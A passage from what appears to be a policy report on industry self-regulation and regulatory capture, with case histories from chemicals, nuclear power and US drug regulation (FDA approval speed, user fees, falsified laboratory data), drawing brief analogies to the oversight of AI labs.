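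Some agencies have promised regulatory relief in the written terms of a programme. OSHA's Voluntary Protection Program exempts workplaces from routine inspections if they maintain a comprehensive safety system and low injury rates. The EPA's Performance Track offered less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. Firms can plan more easily with a written promise than with an inspector's goodwill. Both programmes admitted only firms with good track records, and Toffel and Short recommend this kind of screening. But an agency that stops routine inspections loses one way to learn that a firm's performance has declined. Toffel and Short also cite congressional auditors who found in 2004, more than twenty years after the Voluntary Protection Program began, that OSHA lacked the data to assess fully whether its voluntary programmes worked.

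### Did the firms earn the relief?

Inspecting self-policing firms less can help the public as well as the firms. Suppose an agency can make 100 inspections a year. It supervises 100 plants that police themselves, 5 per cent of which have a serious violation, and 100 other plants, 25 per cent of which do. If it divides its visits equally, it will find 15 violations on average. If it makes 20 visits to the self-policing plants and 80 to the others, it will find 21. This matters to agencies with small budgets. In the 1990s, about half of US states told the EPA that they lacked the resources to meet their inspection commitments. But the gain depends on the self-policing plants being safer. If the two groups are equally safe, shifting visits will find no more violations, and if the self-policing plants are worse, it will find fewer.

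Estimates of how much 33/50 reduced members' emissions differ widely. Members' releases of the target chemicals fell by 59 per cent between 1990 and 1996, while releases by firms that stayed out fell by 43 per cent. Innes and Sam estimate that the programme cut members' emissions by more than 45 per cent of their 1990 level, mostly in the first year. An earlier estimate by Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon was below 19 per cent. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna argued that the effect disappears after accounting for changes over time that affected all firms. If they are right, regulators scrutinised members less even though joining had not made them cleaner.

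The case for the Audit Policy is stronger. Toffel and Short looked at accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, which regular audits ought to help prevent. After facilities reported themselves, their number of accidental releases fell by 20 per cent relative to their matches. The fall was 23 per cent at facilities with clean records and 7 per cent at the others, where it was too small to distinguish from chance. The relief therefore went to the group that improved. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that the relief was warranted and that firms which reported themselves also complied better with the law.

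The facilities reported the accident figures themselves, which is a weakness. Violation records would have a different one, because inspectors who visit a plant less often have fewer chances to catch violations. Neither weakness is serious enough to dismiss the finding. An AI regulator that relied on labs' own incident reports would face the first one too.

Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme, did worse. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the environmental performance of its members with that of other chemical firms. They found no evidence that members improved faster, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. They attributed this to opportunism. The programme had no explicit sanctions in the period they examined, so a firm could benefit from its reputation without doing the work. They concluded that effective self-regulation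 is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

The industry objected that the programme had changed. By 2002, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Lenox told the newspaper that the chemical industry as a whole was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. The comparison with non-members therefore matters, because a trade association could have truthfully reported falling emissions among its members even if the programme had contributed nothing.

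Together with Li and Khanna's result, this looks like relief that firms hadn't earned, since OSHA made fewer planned visits to members of a programme whose members weren't improving any faster than non-members. But King and Lenox measured pollution, while OSHA inspects for workplace safety, and a firm can do well at one and badly at the other. Still, OSHA would have needed some evidence that members were safer to justify fewer visits, and membership alone was poor evidence.

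In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel later studied when a promise to self-police leads to real changes, again using facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor past records were less likely to follow through, which fits the pattern in accidental releases.

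Regulators that reward self-policing with fewer inspections weaken the close watching that helps make it work. A 17 per cent reduction may do little harm, but exempting a firm altogether is more dangerous. The finding about threats also poses a problem for responsive regulation, which relies on the firm knowing that penalties will follow if persuasion fails. Regulators can reconcile the two if they keep inspecting and keep their penalties available, but don't threaten a particular firm to get its promise to police itself.

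### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

The chemical industry tried to police itself without sanctions. The American nuclear power industry built a much tougher system, which its regulator openly relied on until a court intervened.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and mistakes by its operators made the accident worse. According to a history of operator training by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, Forrest Remick had already found that training too often relied on rote memory and indifferent course coordinators. He had also doubted whether the official examinations covered what mattered for safety. Within the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a self-regulatory organisation that inspects its members' plants and accredits their training programmes.

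Congress also wanted the NRC to deal with training, and included a section on it in the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982. The NRC responded in 1985 with a policy statement instead of a rule. The statement listed five elements as "essential to acceptable training programs" but, as the appeals court later noted in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, did not require utilities to adopt them. It also encouraged but did not require utilities to seek INPO accreditation. A Justice Department brief describes the NRC as putting off a rule for at least two years to give the industry a chance to reach the law's goals without one. The policy also left officials some discretion over inspection and enforcement in the areas it covered, though the NRC later removed that discretion. For a few years, then, utilities faced less supervision of their training and had held off a binding rule.

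INPO used the time to accredit 131 training programmes at 31 sites by early 1986. The NRC was impressed but worried about the programmes not yet accredited, and INPO's president, Zack Pate, committed the organisation to tight deadlines. Pate said INPO would publicly identify utilities that missed them, and those utilities would "suffer considerable public embarrassment", according to another NRC history.

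Embarrassment would be a weak sanction in most industries, but several features of nuclear power made it effective. One was that every utility with a reactor stood to lose from an accident at anyone else's. Three Mile Island had damaged the whole industry, and a second accident might have ended it. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees treats this shared danger as the foundation of INPO's authority. A careless chemical company could also hurt its industry's reputation, but few people would have closed every chemical plant in the country because of one leak.

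INPO also put pressure on chief executives, who had the power to improve their plants. Rees describes annual meetings where INPO showed them how it had rated each utility's plants. An executive whose plant had done badly sat among peers who had seen the rating and knew that the plant put their own businesses at risk. Responsible Care put no comparable pressure on executives in its early years.

The utilities also had less reason than most companies to keep secrets from each other. Each sold electricity mainly in its own territory at prices set under state supervision, so a utility lost no customers by helping another run its reactor safely. The members of a planned standards body for AI would compete directly for customers and staff.

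Finally, INPO had the NRC's backing. The policy statement said that the NRC would consider further action after two years, depending on how well the industry's programmes had worked. A utility that ignored INPO therefore risked prompting a binding rule for all of them, which gave the others a reason to press it to comply. Peer pressure shouldn't get sole credit for what it and government power achieved together. The accreditation figures also measure only whether utilities brought their training up to INPO's standard, not how much safer the plants became.

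Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected to leaving training to the industry and petitioned the NRC for binding rules in 1986. The dispute reached the federal appeals court in Washington, where Chief Judge Wald (1990), writing for the court, considered whether the NRC had to issue mandatory training requirements or could publish a policy statement that "encourages, but does not compel" utilities to act. On 17 April 1990 the court held that Congress had directed the NRC to create mandatory requirements and that the policy statement did not meet that requirement. It sent the matter back to the NRC, which asked the full court to rehear the case. According to the NRC, the court refused that June.

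The ruling depended on what the law required of the NRC, so a better record at INPO would not have saved the policy statement. An industry programme can satisfy the regulator and still leave the regulator in breach of its own duties. The NRC issued a binding rule on training in 1993, about eight years after the policy statement, so accreditation did not permanently spare the utilities from one.

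## What happened when drug makers built laboratories before the law required them?

The nuclear utilities set up their own inspectors after an accident and delayed a binding rule for some years. Some American drug makers had laboratories long before any law required them, and in 1902 the largest seem to have wanted a mandate. Federal testing rules tightened again in 1938, 1962 and 1978, and the large companies did not always welcome the changes.

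| Change | Who could test | What set it off | Who shaped it | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1902: licences for makers of vaccines and serums | Large makers, some health departments, a small federal laboratory | Tetanus deaths after antitoxin treatment and vaccination | Probably the large makers, with federal health officials | Several small makers, which closed |
| 1938: safety tests before sale | Larger companies and a doctors' association | Deaths from a medicine nobody had tested for toxicity | Congress, which already had a drug bill before it | Companies that had sold new drugs without safety tests |
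| 1962: proof that drugs work | Large companies and the doctors they paid | Birth defects caused by thalidomide | Congress, then the federal drug agency | Makers of older drugs that lacked good trials |
| 1978: rules for laboratories | Companies and the laboratories they hired | False or careless animal data | The federal drug agency | Laboratories that kept poor records |

### Licences for vaccines and antitoxins

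In the 1890s doctors began treating diphtheria, which killed many children, with an antitoxin. To make it, a producer injected a horse with increasing doses of diphtheria toxin, drew its blood and bottled the serum. Tests on guinea pigs showed whether a batch was strong enough and could also reveal contamination. Smallpox vaccine came from the sores of infected calves. *Early smallpox vaccine manufacturing in the United States* (Esparza, Lederman and colleagues, 2020) describes most of the "vaccine farms" that produced it as small businesses with a stable and an operating room.

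Two drug companies, Parke-Davis of Detroit and H. K. Mulford of Philadelphia, invested much more. Mulford hired a University of Pennsylvania bacteriologist in 1894, then built laboratories and hired more scientists (Emrich 2015, *Diphtheria Antitoxin, Biologicals, and the Growth of Mulford and Lederle Laboratories*). The companies had help from New York City's health board and the federal Hygienic Laboratory, which were both making antitoxin by 1895 and gave technical advice to manufacturers that asked for it. The Hygienic Laboratory later inspected those manufacturers.

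In the autumn of 1901, 13 children in St Louis died of tetanus after treatment with antitoxin from an infected horse. A part-time bacteriologist and a janitor had made the serum for the city health department. The department's older stock had run out, so it distributed the new batch without testing it on guinea pigs. In Camden, New Jersey, about 80 people caught tetanus soon after smallpox vaccination, and 11 died. Almost all the vaccine had come from Mulford, one of the best-equipped makers in the country. The local health board decided that the infection had entered the wounds after vaccination, but many people continued to suspect the vaccine.

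Parke, Davis & Co. (1902) denied that any of the deaths in Camden and several other cities had followed the use of its vaccine, in a letter to a medical journal titled *Parke, Davis & Company’s Vaccine Virus*. Any maker could have written the same letter, so doctors could learn very little from it. A federal licence that depended on an inspection would have been more convincing.

The companies also feared that governments would take over the business. Massachusetts already made antitoxin and was moving towards making smallpox vaccine. The US Department of Agriculture was giving away animal vaccines despite Parke-Davis's protests, and Mulford had sued several times to stop public production. In 1917 a federal health official told manufacturers that if regulation had failed, governments would have made these products instead. The companies may therefore have wanted regulation in order to avoid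 government production.

Congress passed the Biologics Control Act in 1902, within three months of its introduction, without hearings, floor debate or a recorded vote. The act banned the sale of vaccines, serums and similar products across state lines unless the maker had a federal licence. The same Senate leaders held up a general food and drug law, which some industries opposed, until 1906. The historian Jonathan Liebenau concluded that the large manufacturers were behind the 1902 act. The contrast between the two laws makes that plausible, but it is an inference, because the archives no longer hold the federal health service's papers on the bill. Other historians credit the Medical Society of the District of Columbia with proposing the act.

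Parke-Davis's attitude after the law passed is better documented. In August 1902 it wrote to what became the Public Health Service that "the regulations cannot be too stringent for us". It suggested requiring expert staff, examinations of the animals, sanitary buildings and strict tests before release. The first regulations, in 1903, included none of these requirements and covered only licensing and inspection procedures. Officials added a contamination test for smallpox vaccine in 1906 and broader manufacturing rules in 1909. Parke-Davis may have influenced these additions, but any competent bacteriologist might have suggested the same things. The evidence that industry influenced potency standards is stronger. Antitoxin manufacturers and the pharmacists' association asked for a standard antitoxin to measure their products against, and the service began issuing one in 1905.

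The law drove some small makers out of business. Federal inspectors recommended refusing licences to four of the first ten plants they visited, though two of the four then fixed their faults. The Surgeon General reported that several establishments closed rather than submit to inspection. *An Analysis of the United States and United Kingdom Smallpox Epidemics (1901–5)* puts the number of firms that went out of business at four.

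The law raised the cost of entering the market but did not close it. Esparza and colleagues list 14 of the best-known vaccine farms in 1897 but only eight licensed makers of smallpox vaccine in 1912. Comparing those counts may overstate the law's effect, because many farms had been short-lived even before the law and at least two of the 14 were still in business in 1912 under other names. One of these was basically a one-man operation, so a maker did not have to be large to get a licence. New companies also entered, including Lederle in 1906. Massachusetts's state laboratory received licence number 64 in 1917, according to UMass Medical School's *Division of Biologic Laboratories in the Early 20th Century*.

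It is harder to tell what happened to prices. In early 1904 newspapers accused antitoxin makers of colluding to raise them by half. Parke, Davis & Co. (1904), in *Correspondence*, replied that it had replaced its two grades of antitoxin with one. The weaker grade had cost $1.50 per 1,000 units and the stronger one $2.25, while the new product was listed at $2.00. Buyers of the weaker grade therefore lost the cheapest option and paid a third more, while buyers of the stronger grade paid 11 per cent less. The new package also included a device for injecting the serum. The company mentioned its federal licence and offered to pay for an expert, chosen by the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, to inspect its laboratories and its costs. None of this settles whether the makers had colluded.

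After pressure from manufacturers, New York City stopped selling antitoxin to other cities in 1903, which reduced competition from public laboratories. But competition from New York State's laboratory grew. It gave out more antitoxin in an average month of 1909 than in all of 1902, according to the Wadsworth Center's *Antitoxin Laboratory*.

Even if the large makers secretly wrote the 1902 law, it would be hard to call it regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss's test requires both effort by the industry and a shift away from the public interest, and there is little sign of such a shift here. Bacterial contamination of vaccines fell sharply after the law. Vaccination had often left people with arms too sore to work for days or weeks, and this became unusual.

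Officials and manufacturers later cooperated closely. In late 1917 the Public Health Service asked the makers of three serums to send it samples from every batch and to wait for clearance before selling. The Service doubted that it had the legal power to require this, but the makers agreed. By 1932 the practice covered every licensed product.

The makers were less willing to let officials judge whether their products worked. In 1914 their trade association opposed a bill to strengthen the law, partly because it believed, apparently wrongly, that the bill would let officials refuse licences for ineffective products. The power to refuse them mattered because a licence number on the label looked like a government endorsement, and officials had licensed many bacterial vaccines that later proved largely useless.

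### The doctors' testing council

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main organisation of American doctors, had already set up a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry in 1905, which reviewed drugs and published its opinions. The council was an early third-party evaluator, independent of the manufacturers. They did not have to submit their products to it, and it could not stop anyone from selling a drug.

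In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee decided to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug already sold in solid form. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze, and added raspberry flavouring. The company's laboratory checked only the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, according to a history by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal medicines regulator. EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* notes that other laboratories had already published reports that the solvent was toxic to animals. Massengill named the product Elixir Sulfanilamide and never submitted it to the AMA's council. It killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* (Akst, 2013).

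The AMA reacted quickly once doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths. Its chemists identified the poison, and it issued warnings through newspapers and radio. But the council could vet a drug in advance only if the maker submitted it, and a careless company was less likely to do so. Doctors could have treated the lack of council approval as a warning, but some prescribed the elixir anyway. A body that tests AI models only with the developer's agreement has the same weakness.

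Selling a toxic drug was not illegal in 1937. Federal officials could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. A bill to replace the 1906 food and drug law had been before Congress since 1933, and the deaths helped it pass. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to test new drugs for safety and submit the results to the FDA before selling them.

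The council's work still influenced later regulation. In a history of clinical trials, the FDA describes how it increasingly took over responsibility for testing standards that the council and two private compilers of drug standards had set voluntarily. But this influence belonged mainly to doctors and pharmacists, who did not have to obey the resulting rules the way drug manufacturers did.

### Large companies in court over drug trials

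The 1938 law made companies show that a drug was safe, but they ran or paid for the tests and decided much of what the FDA saw. Some abused this control. *Competitive Problems in the Drug Industry* (Lemke, 1979), a report for the US Senate, describes the case of MER/29, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The FDA approved it on data from its maker, the William S. Merrell Company. People who had worked on the animal studies later revealed that the company's submission left out some results and falsified others.

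Paul Lowinger, a doctor who tested drugs for companies, told senators in 1968 that he had helped prepare 27 reports, all of which found signs of toxicity, and that the companies had sent only nine to the FDA. The agency replied that before 1962 the law had not required companies to tell it about every study. The companies had test records that an inspector would want but had no right to see in full.

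The law changed after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States. The Drug Amendments of 1962 required drug makers to report regularly to the FDA. They also required "substantial evidence" that a drug had the effect its maker claimed, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. A controlled trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who take something else or nothing, so that doctors don't credit the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

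Large companies with research departments could afford such trials more easily than small ones could, so if they had wanted to raise their rivals' costs, they would have had reason to support a strict definition of a controlled trial. Instead, some of the largest went to court. *Upjohn Company v. Finch* (Kent, 1969) records that Upjohn sued the government in 1969 and that the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade body, joined as a friend of the court.

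That September the FDA issued rules on what counted as an adequate and well-controlled trial, for old drugs as well as new ones. The rules threatened the continued sale of thousands of products introduced before 1962, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association v. Finch* (1970). The association sued and won because the FDA had issued the rules without first asking for comments.

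The FDA issued the criteria again in May 1970 and the association sued again, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970). This time the association challenged the agency's authority to set such criteria at all, and lost. Pfizer, which Judge Friendly called "a prominent pharmaceutical manufacturer", separately challenged an FDA order issued that July.

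Companies also fought over procedure. The rules let the FDA withdraw a drug's approval without a hearing if the maker could not point to a single adequate trial (*Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson*, Fourth Circuit, 1972). In 1973 the Supreme Court upheld this approach in general, but decided that Hynson had offered enough evidence to deserve a hearing.

Employing scientists had not made these companies cooperative, most likely because the rules threatened products they already sold. A research department could run a proper trial of an old drug but could not make the drug work, so a company that ran the trial might lose a profitable product. Parke-Davis faced no such risk in 1902, when it asked for strict rules that it expected to meet. The lawsuits don't prove this explanation, since they record the companies' legal arguments, not their private reasons. The first lawsuit also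 included a fair complaint about how the FDA had made its rules.

An AI lab could similarly support mandatory tests for future models but resist a rule that reopened its decision to release a model its customers already relied on.

### False and careless animal data

A regulator learns little from controlled trials if the data are false. Companies test drugs on animals before giving them to people, and in the early 1970s the FDA hardly ever checked how they ran these tests. Other scientists rarely checked either, because companies were less likely to publish animal studies than clinical trials. Alexander Schmidt, who led the FDA in the mid-1970s, told Congress that the reliability of these data was something "we have simply never been active in regulating", as Lemke reports.

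FDA inspectors found serious discrepancies between the original records of the drug company G. D. Searle and the summaries it had submitted. The records for Flagyl, a drug for a common infection, included notes on animals that had died before the reported feedings. The FDA scientist Adrian Gross said the study of Aldactone, a drug for high blood pressure and fluid retention, tended to find as many tumours as possible in untreated animals and as few as possible in treated ones.

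A few errors of this kind can hide a danger. Suppose 10 of 100 treated animals and 5 of 100 untreated ones have tumours. If a laboratory misses three tumours in the first group and counts two harmless growths as tumours in the second, it will report seven in each, and the drug will seem not to cause tumours.

The FDA's task force on Searle concluded that the agency had to be able to rely on companies' data to do its work, and that with Searle "we have no basis for such reliance now". Searle protested that the FDA had drawn its conclusions without all the facts. It blamed a computer error, corrections its pathologist had made after a second look, and technical mistakes such as sometimes weighing the feed containers along with the food. Searle had paid an outside laboratory for a companion study of Aldactone, which also found the drug safe, but Gross doubted that conclusion too.

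The worst case was itself an outside laboratory, Industrial Bio-Test in Illinois, the largest private testing laboratory in the country. It had carried out about 22,000 studies for companies and government agencies, more than a third of all tests done in private American laboratories. A former assistant toxicologist later testified that his supervisor had made up body weights for rats when the laboratory had no records of them. Workers replaced dead animals with live ones without noting it. Lemke reports that in one study the laboratory examined only a small share of the tumours and overstated the number of animals it had examined.

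Industrial Bio-Test depended on the companies whose products it tested. In 1975 it sent its largest customer, the chemical company Monsanto, a draft report that described an industrial chemical as "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked the laboratory to write that the chemical did not appear to cause cancer, and it did. The supervisor accused of inventing the weights worked at Monsanto both before and after his time at the laboratory. In 1983 a jury convicted him and two former colleagues of fraud over studies that included tests of an antibacterial soap ingredient, which the FDA had approved based on the laboratory's reports.

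Investigators assessed differently how common such problems were. Schmidt said unreliable data were more widespread than he would have guessed, but he thought sloppy science was more common than fraud. A government review panel concluded in 1977 that deliberate falsification did not seem to be pervasive, but that a company's wish to sell its product could unintentionally bias its data. The two views are compatible, since a laboratory can produce useless data without falsifying them. The panel recommended that independent contractors spot-check a sample of animal tests.

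Witnesses at Senate hearings in 1968 and 1969 had wanted to go further. Lowinger proposed a separate federal institute to supervise drug research and approve drugs. Another doctor, A. Dale Console, wanted a central agency to stand between the company and the researcher, so that neither would know who the other was. The researcher could then report a bad result without fear of losing the next contract. Company fees would have helped pay for the agency.

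The FDA left the companies in charge of testing and regulated how laboratories worked. According to Peterson's *FDA GLP Regulations*, it proposed its Good Laboratory Practice rules in 1976 and made them final in 1978. A laboratory had to write a plan before a study began, keep the original data, and have a quality assurance unit check the work independently of the staff running the study. The FDA then began a large programme of laboratory inspections.

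In the terms used for AI labs, this was an audit rather than a product test. An inspector could now catch a laboratory that made up animals' weights or swapped the animals, because the original records had to match the report. The rules offered less protection against a company that chose a weak study and carried it out perfectly, and they left the laboratory working for the company that paid it.

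By 1984 inspectors had found that a large majority of laboratories were following the rules, and the FDA proposed making the rules less burdensome. This was a form of supervisory relief, but the agency offered it only after several years of inspections, and to every laboratory the rules covered, including those that had kept poor records until the law required better ones.

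## Do experienced drug companies get faster approval, and is that capture?

Companies that have already taken many drugs through the FDA have tended to get the next one approved sooner. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (2004), Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues followed 766 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. Fifteen months after submission, the FDA had approved more than 40 per cent of the drugs from the largest companies but only 15 per cent of those from small ones. About a quarter of the small companies' drugs were never approved.

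A long delay can ruin a start-up with one drug and anxious investors, while a large company can wait. The gap in approval times therefore benefits large companies, and many scholars assumed that these companies had arranged it. The economist George Stigler, who did much to shape the theory of regulatory capture, advised inferring a regulation's purpose from its actual effects. By that reasoning, large companies have captured drug review if it favours them.

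Olson (1997), in *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval*, offered a more innocent explanation. She examined applications that the FDA reviewed between 1990 and 1992 and adjusted for differences between the drugs. Companies that spent heavily on research got quicker reviews, as did those with more employees and those with more applications before the agency. Olson argued that reviewers worry about approving a dangerous or useless drug, so they treat what they know about the company as a clue to the drug's quality. Less diversified companies also got quicker reviews, which is hard to explain by political influence because a diversified company probably has at least as much of it as a specialized one.

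Olson's sample included only drugs that the FDA had approved. When Carpenter and colleagues added unapproved drugs to their own data, the estimated effect of company size more than doubled. Olson may therefore have underestimated the advantage of large firms, but the larger estimate doesn't show where that advantage came from.

### How a neutral agency can favour firms it knows

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who later helped devise the three-part test for capture, built a mathematical model of drug approval in *Protection without Capture* (2004). In the model, established companies still get faster decisions even when no company has more political influence or better products than another.

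The agency in the model gains from approving a useful drug, because patients want it, and loses if the drug proves dangerous. Recalling a dangerous drug would only confirm that the agency had made a mistake, so Carpenter treats approval as irreversible. Waiting annoys patients and companies but gives the agency time to learn more.

An invented example shows why the agency might wait longer for an unfamiliar company's drug. Suppose approval is worth 10 to the agency, minus whatever harm the drug does. Another trial would reveal the harm, but the delay would leave the agency worse off by 1. The agency thinks a newcomer's drug is equally likely to do harm of 2 or 14. It knows a second company's work well and expects that company's drug to do harm of 7 or 9. A third company is also familiar but has a slightly worse record.

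| Company | Possible harm | Average harm | Gain from approving now | Average gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 2 or 14 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Familiar, average record | 7 or 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Familiar, slightly worse record | 8 or 9 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Waiting for the trial is worthwhile for the newcomer's drug because the trial might prevent a disaster. Half the time the agency would approve the drug and gain 8, and half the time it would reject it and gain nothing. That averages 4, or 3 after subtracting 1 for the delay. The trial wouldn't change the decision for the two familiar companies, so the agency approves their drugs at once, even the one it expects to be worse than the newcomer's. The agency isn't favouring the familiar companies, and it doesn't dislike uncertainty for its own sake.

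In Carpenter's full model, trial results arrive continuously, and the agency uses them to update its estimate of the drug's danger. Its uncertainty after *t* months of review is

S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²),

where *s* is its uncertainty at the start, measured as a variance, and σ² measures how noisy the trial results are. The agency approves the drug when the estimated danger falls to a certain limit. While uncertainty is high, the limit is strict. As uncertainty falls, the limit relaxes towards the point where expected benefit and expected harm balance.

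Suppose *s* is 4 for a newcomer and 1 for a familiar company, and σ² is 12. After nine months of review, the agency's uncertainty about the newcomer's drug is 1/(1/4 + 9/12) = 1, which is where its uncertainty about the familiar company's drug started. If the agency estimates that the two drugs are equally dangerous, it will approve the familiar company's drug nine months sooner.

The familiar company starts with a lower *s* because the agency learned something from each earlier drug submission about how carefully the company works. In this model, a good laboratory doesn't help a company unless the agency has seen its results. Similarly, an AI lab that tested its models for years but showed nobody the records would start with the same *s* as a newcomer.

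Carpenter adds a second advantage, from patient pressure. Suppose 100 people have a disease and the first drug helps 60 of them. A second drug that also helps 60 per cent of patients would help only 24 of the remaining 40. Fewer people would demand the second drug, so the agency would have less reason to hurry. Large companies benefit from this if they are usually first to treat a disease.

Later drugs may also have to meet a higher standard. Francisco Polidoro examined 291 drugs approved over 35 years, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Old Drug Standards Delay New Drug Approvals* (2020). More than half of the new drugs took over 20 months to win approval when the FDA had more information about older drugs for the same condition, compared with 20 per cent when it had less. An agency's knowledge of existing drugs can slow approval for later ones, even though its knowledge of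 a company can speed up that company's next drug.

### What would tell familiarity from capture?

Carpenter's model and the capture theory both predict that large companies get faster approval, so other predictions are needed to tell them apart. If familiarity is the reason, large companies should have less of an advantage over smaller ones with the same number of past submissions. A company's reputation for safety should matter, and familiarity should help less if the agency loses institutional knowledge, for example because experienced reviewers leave. The advantage of being first should depend on how well patients are organised. If capture is the reason, companies with more political influence should get faster approval than others with similar records.

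Carpenter and colleagues tested several of these predictions. Among companies of similar size, about six more past submissions were associated with a review three months shorter. Accounting for past submissions reduced the apparent effect of size by almost a third, and also accounting for mergers brought the total reduction to about half. Familiarity and patient politics together explained as much as 70 per cent of the advantage.

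The evidence for political influence was weak. Lobbying had no consistent effect after accounting for past submissions. Foreign companies, which US law bars from contributing directly to election campaigns, got approval about two months sooner than American ones. Older companies waited longer for approval, although according to capture theory they should have had the strongest interest in keeping rivals out.

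The study used lobbying figures from 1997 and 1998 to represent two decades, and one of its lobbying measures still predicted faster approval in a fuller analysis. It also covered only what happened after a company submitted a drug, so it would have missed any influence over the rules for clinical trials or over which drugs companies abandoned early.

A more basic problem is that companies learn too. By its twentieth application, a company knows what reviewers want to see, and the companies that get that far may have been better to begin with. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the results for merged companies point to learning by the FDA, because two large companies that merge have little left to learn about the agency. That's reasonable, but ruling out the selection effect would take an independent measure of how good each drug was. The study makes a fairly strong case that large companies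 didn't buy their faster reviews, but a weaker one that the FDA's familiarity with them was the cause.

### Companies that pay for their own reviews

Since 1992, drug companies have paid for much of the FDA's review work. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, a company pays a fee when it applies for approval, and the FDA commits to deadlines. The listed application fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $233,000 in 1996, according to Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*. The law required the FDA to spend the money on faster and more efficient reviews, and most of it went to hiring. The FDA now aims to decide on most priority drugs within six months and on most others within ten.

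Berndt, Gottschalk and Philipson found that average approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002, and they attribute about two-thirds of the fall to the fee law. The rest would probably have happened without the law.

The fees may also have reduced the advantage of established companies. Olson (2000), in *Regulatory Reform and Bureaucratic Responsiveness to Firms*, compared drugs approved before and after the law and found that reviewers became less responsive to differences between companies. In Carpenter and colleagues' data, the benefit of past submissions fell by half after 1992, but the advantage of size hardly changed. A deadline that covers every applicant limits how long an agency can keep a newcomer waiting, so it would make sense for familiarity to matter less.

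But the fees also make the agency depend on the companies it regulates. In 2008 they paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs, and by the early 2020s their share had risen to roughly two-thirds. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) points out that, by law, fees can only supplement the money Congress provides. Even so, the FDA would struggle to review drugs as quickly without them.

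Congress has to renew the law every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry beforehand. FDA minutes of a session on 26 March 2026 list ten agency officials and seven industry representatives, including people from Pfizer, Bayer, Amgen and Vertex. Patient and consumer groups met the FDA separately. On 20 April officials gave consumer advocates an overview of the proposed agreement, and the advocates raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and researchers' access to data, according to FDA minutes. A month later, officials confirmed to the groups in a half-hour meeting that the negotiations were over.

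These groups could comment, but they weren't present when the two sides bargained, so they had a smaller role than the third party that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

The companies seem to have bargaining power. The FDA had proposed a $10 million penalty for running a drug's first human trials overseas. By April, companies appeared to have replaced it with a $2 million fee reduction for running those trials in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). This is good evidence that companies influence the FDA. It is weak evidence of capture because the penalty would have served the administration's "America First" agenda, and it isn't clear that dropping it left patients worse off.

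The current law expires at the end of September 2027. The FDA published the proposed terms for 2028 to 2032 in August 2026 and took public comments until mid-October. Congress can still change the terms (Holland & Knight, 2026). In November an FDA official said the midterm elections were unlikely to affect the renewal (RAPS, *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*).

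### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

Reviewers who rush to meet a deadline may miss safety problems. In March 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14 per cent of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of other approved drugs. They counted a drug as having a serious problem if it left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious label warning.

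The FDA replied that the study contained errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. For drugs approved between 1993 and 2005, the corrected figures were 15 per cent of the 88 approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of the 226 others.

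That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. With numbers this small, a few disputed warnings matter. If four of the 13 had been counted by mistake, the rate near the deadline would have been about 10 per cent instead of 15.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with a longer period and more measures of safety. They found that approvals clustered just before deadlines and that drugs approved then again had more safety problems. They suspected that deadlines cut short the last stage of review, when officials work out how to warn doctors and patients about risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, disagreed. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and adjusting for other differences between the drugs, they found no robust or statistically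 significant link between approval just before a deadline and safety problems. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had already written to the journal about the 2008 study.

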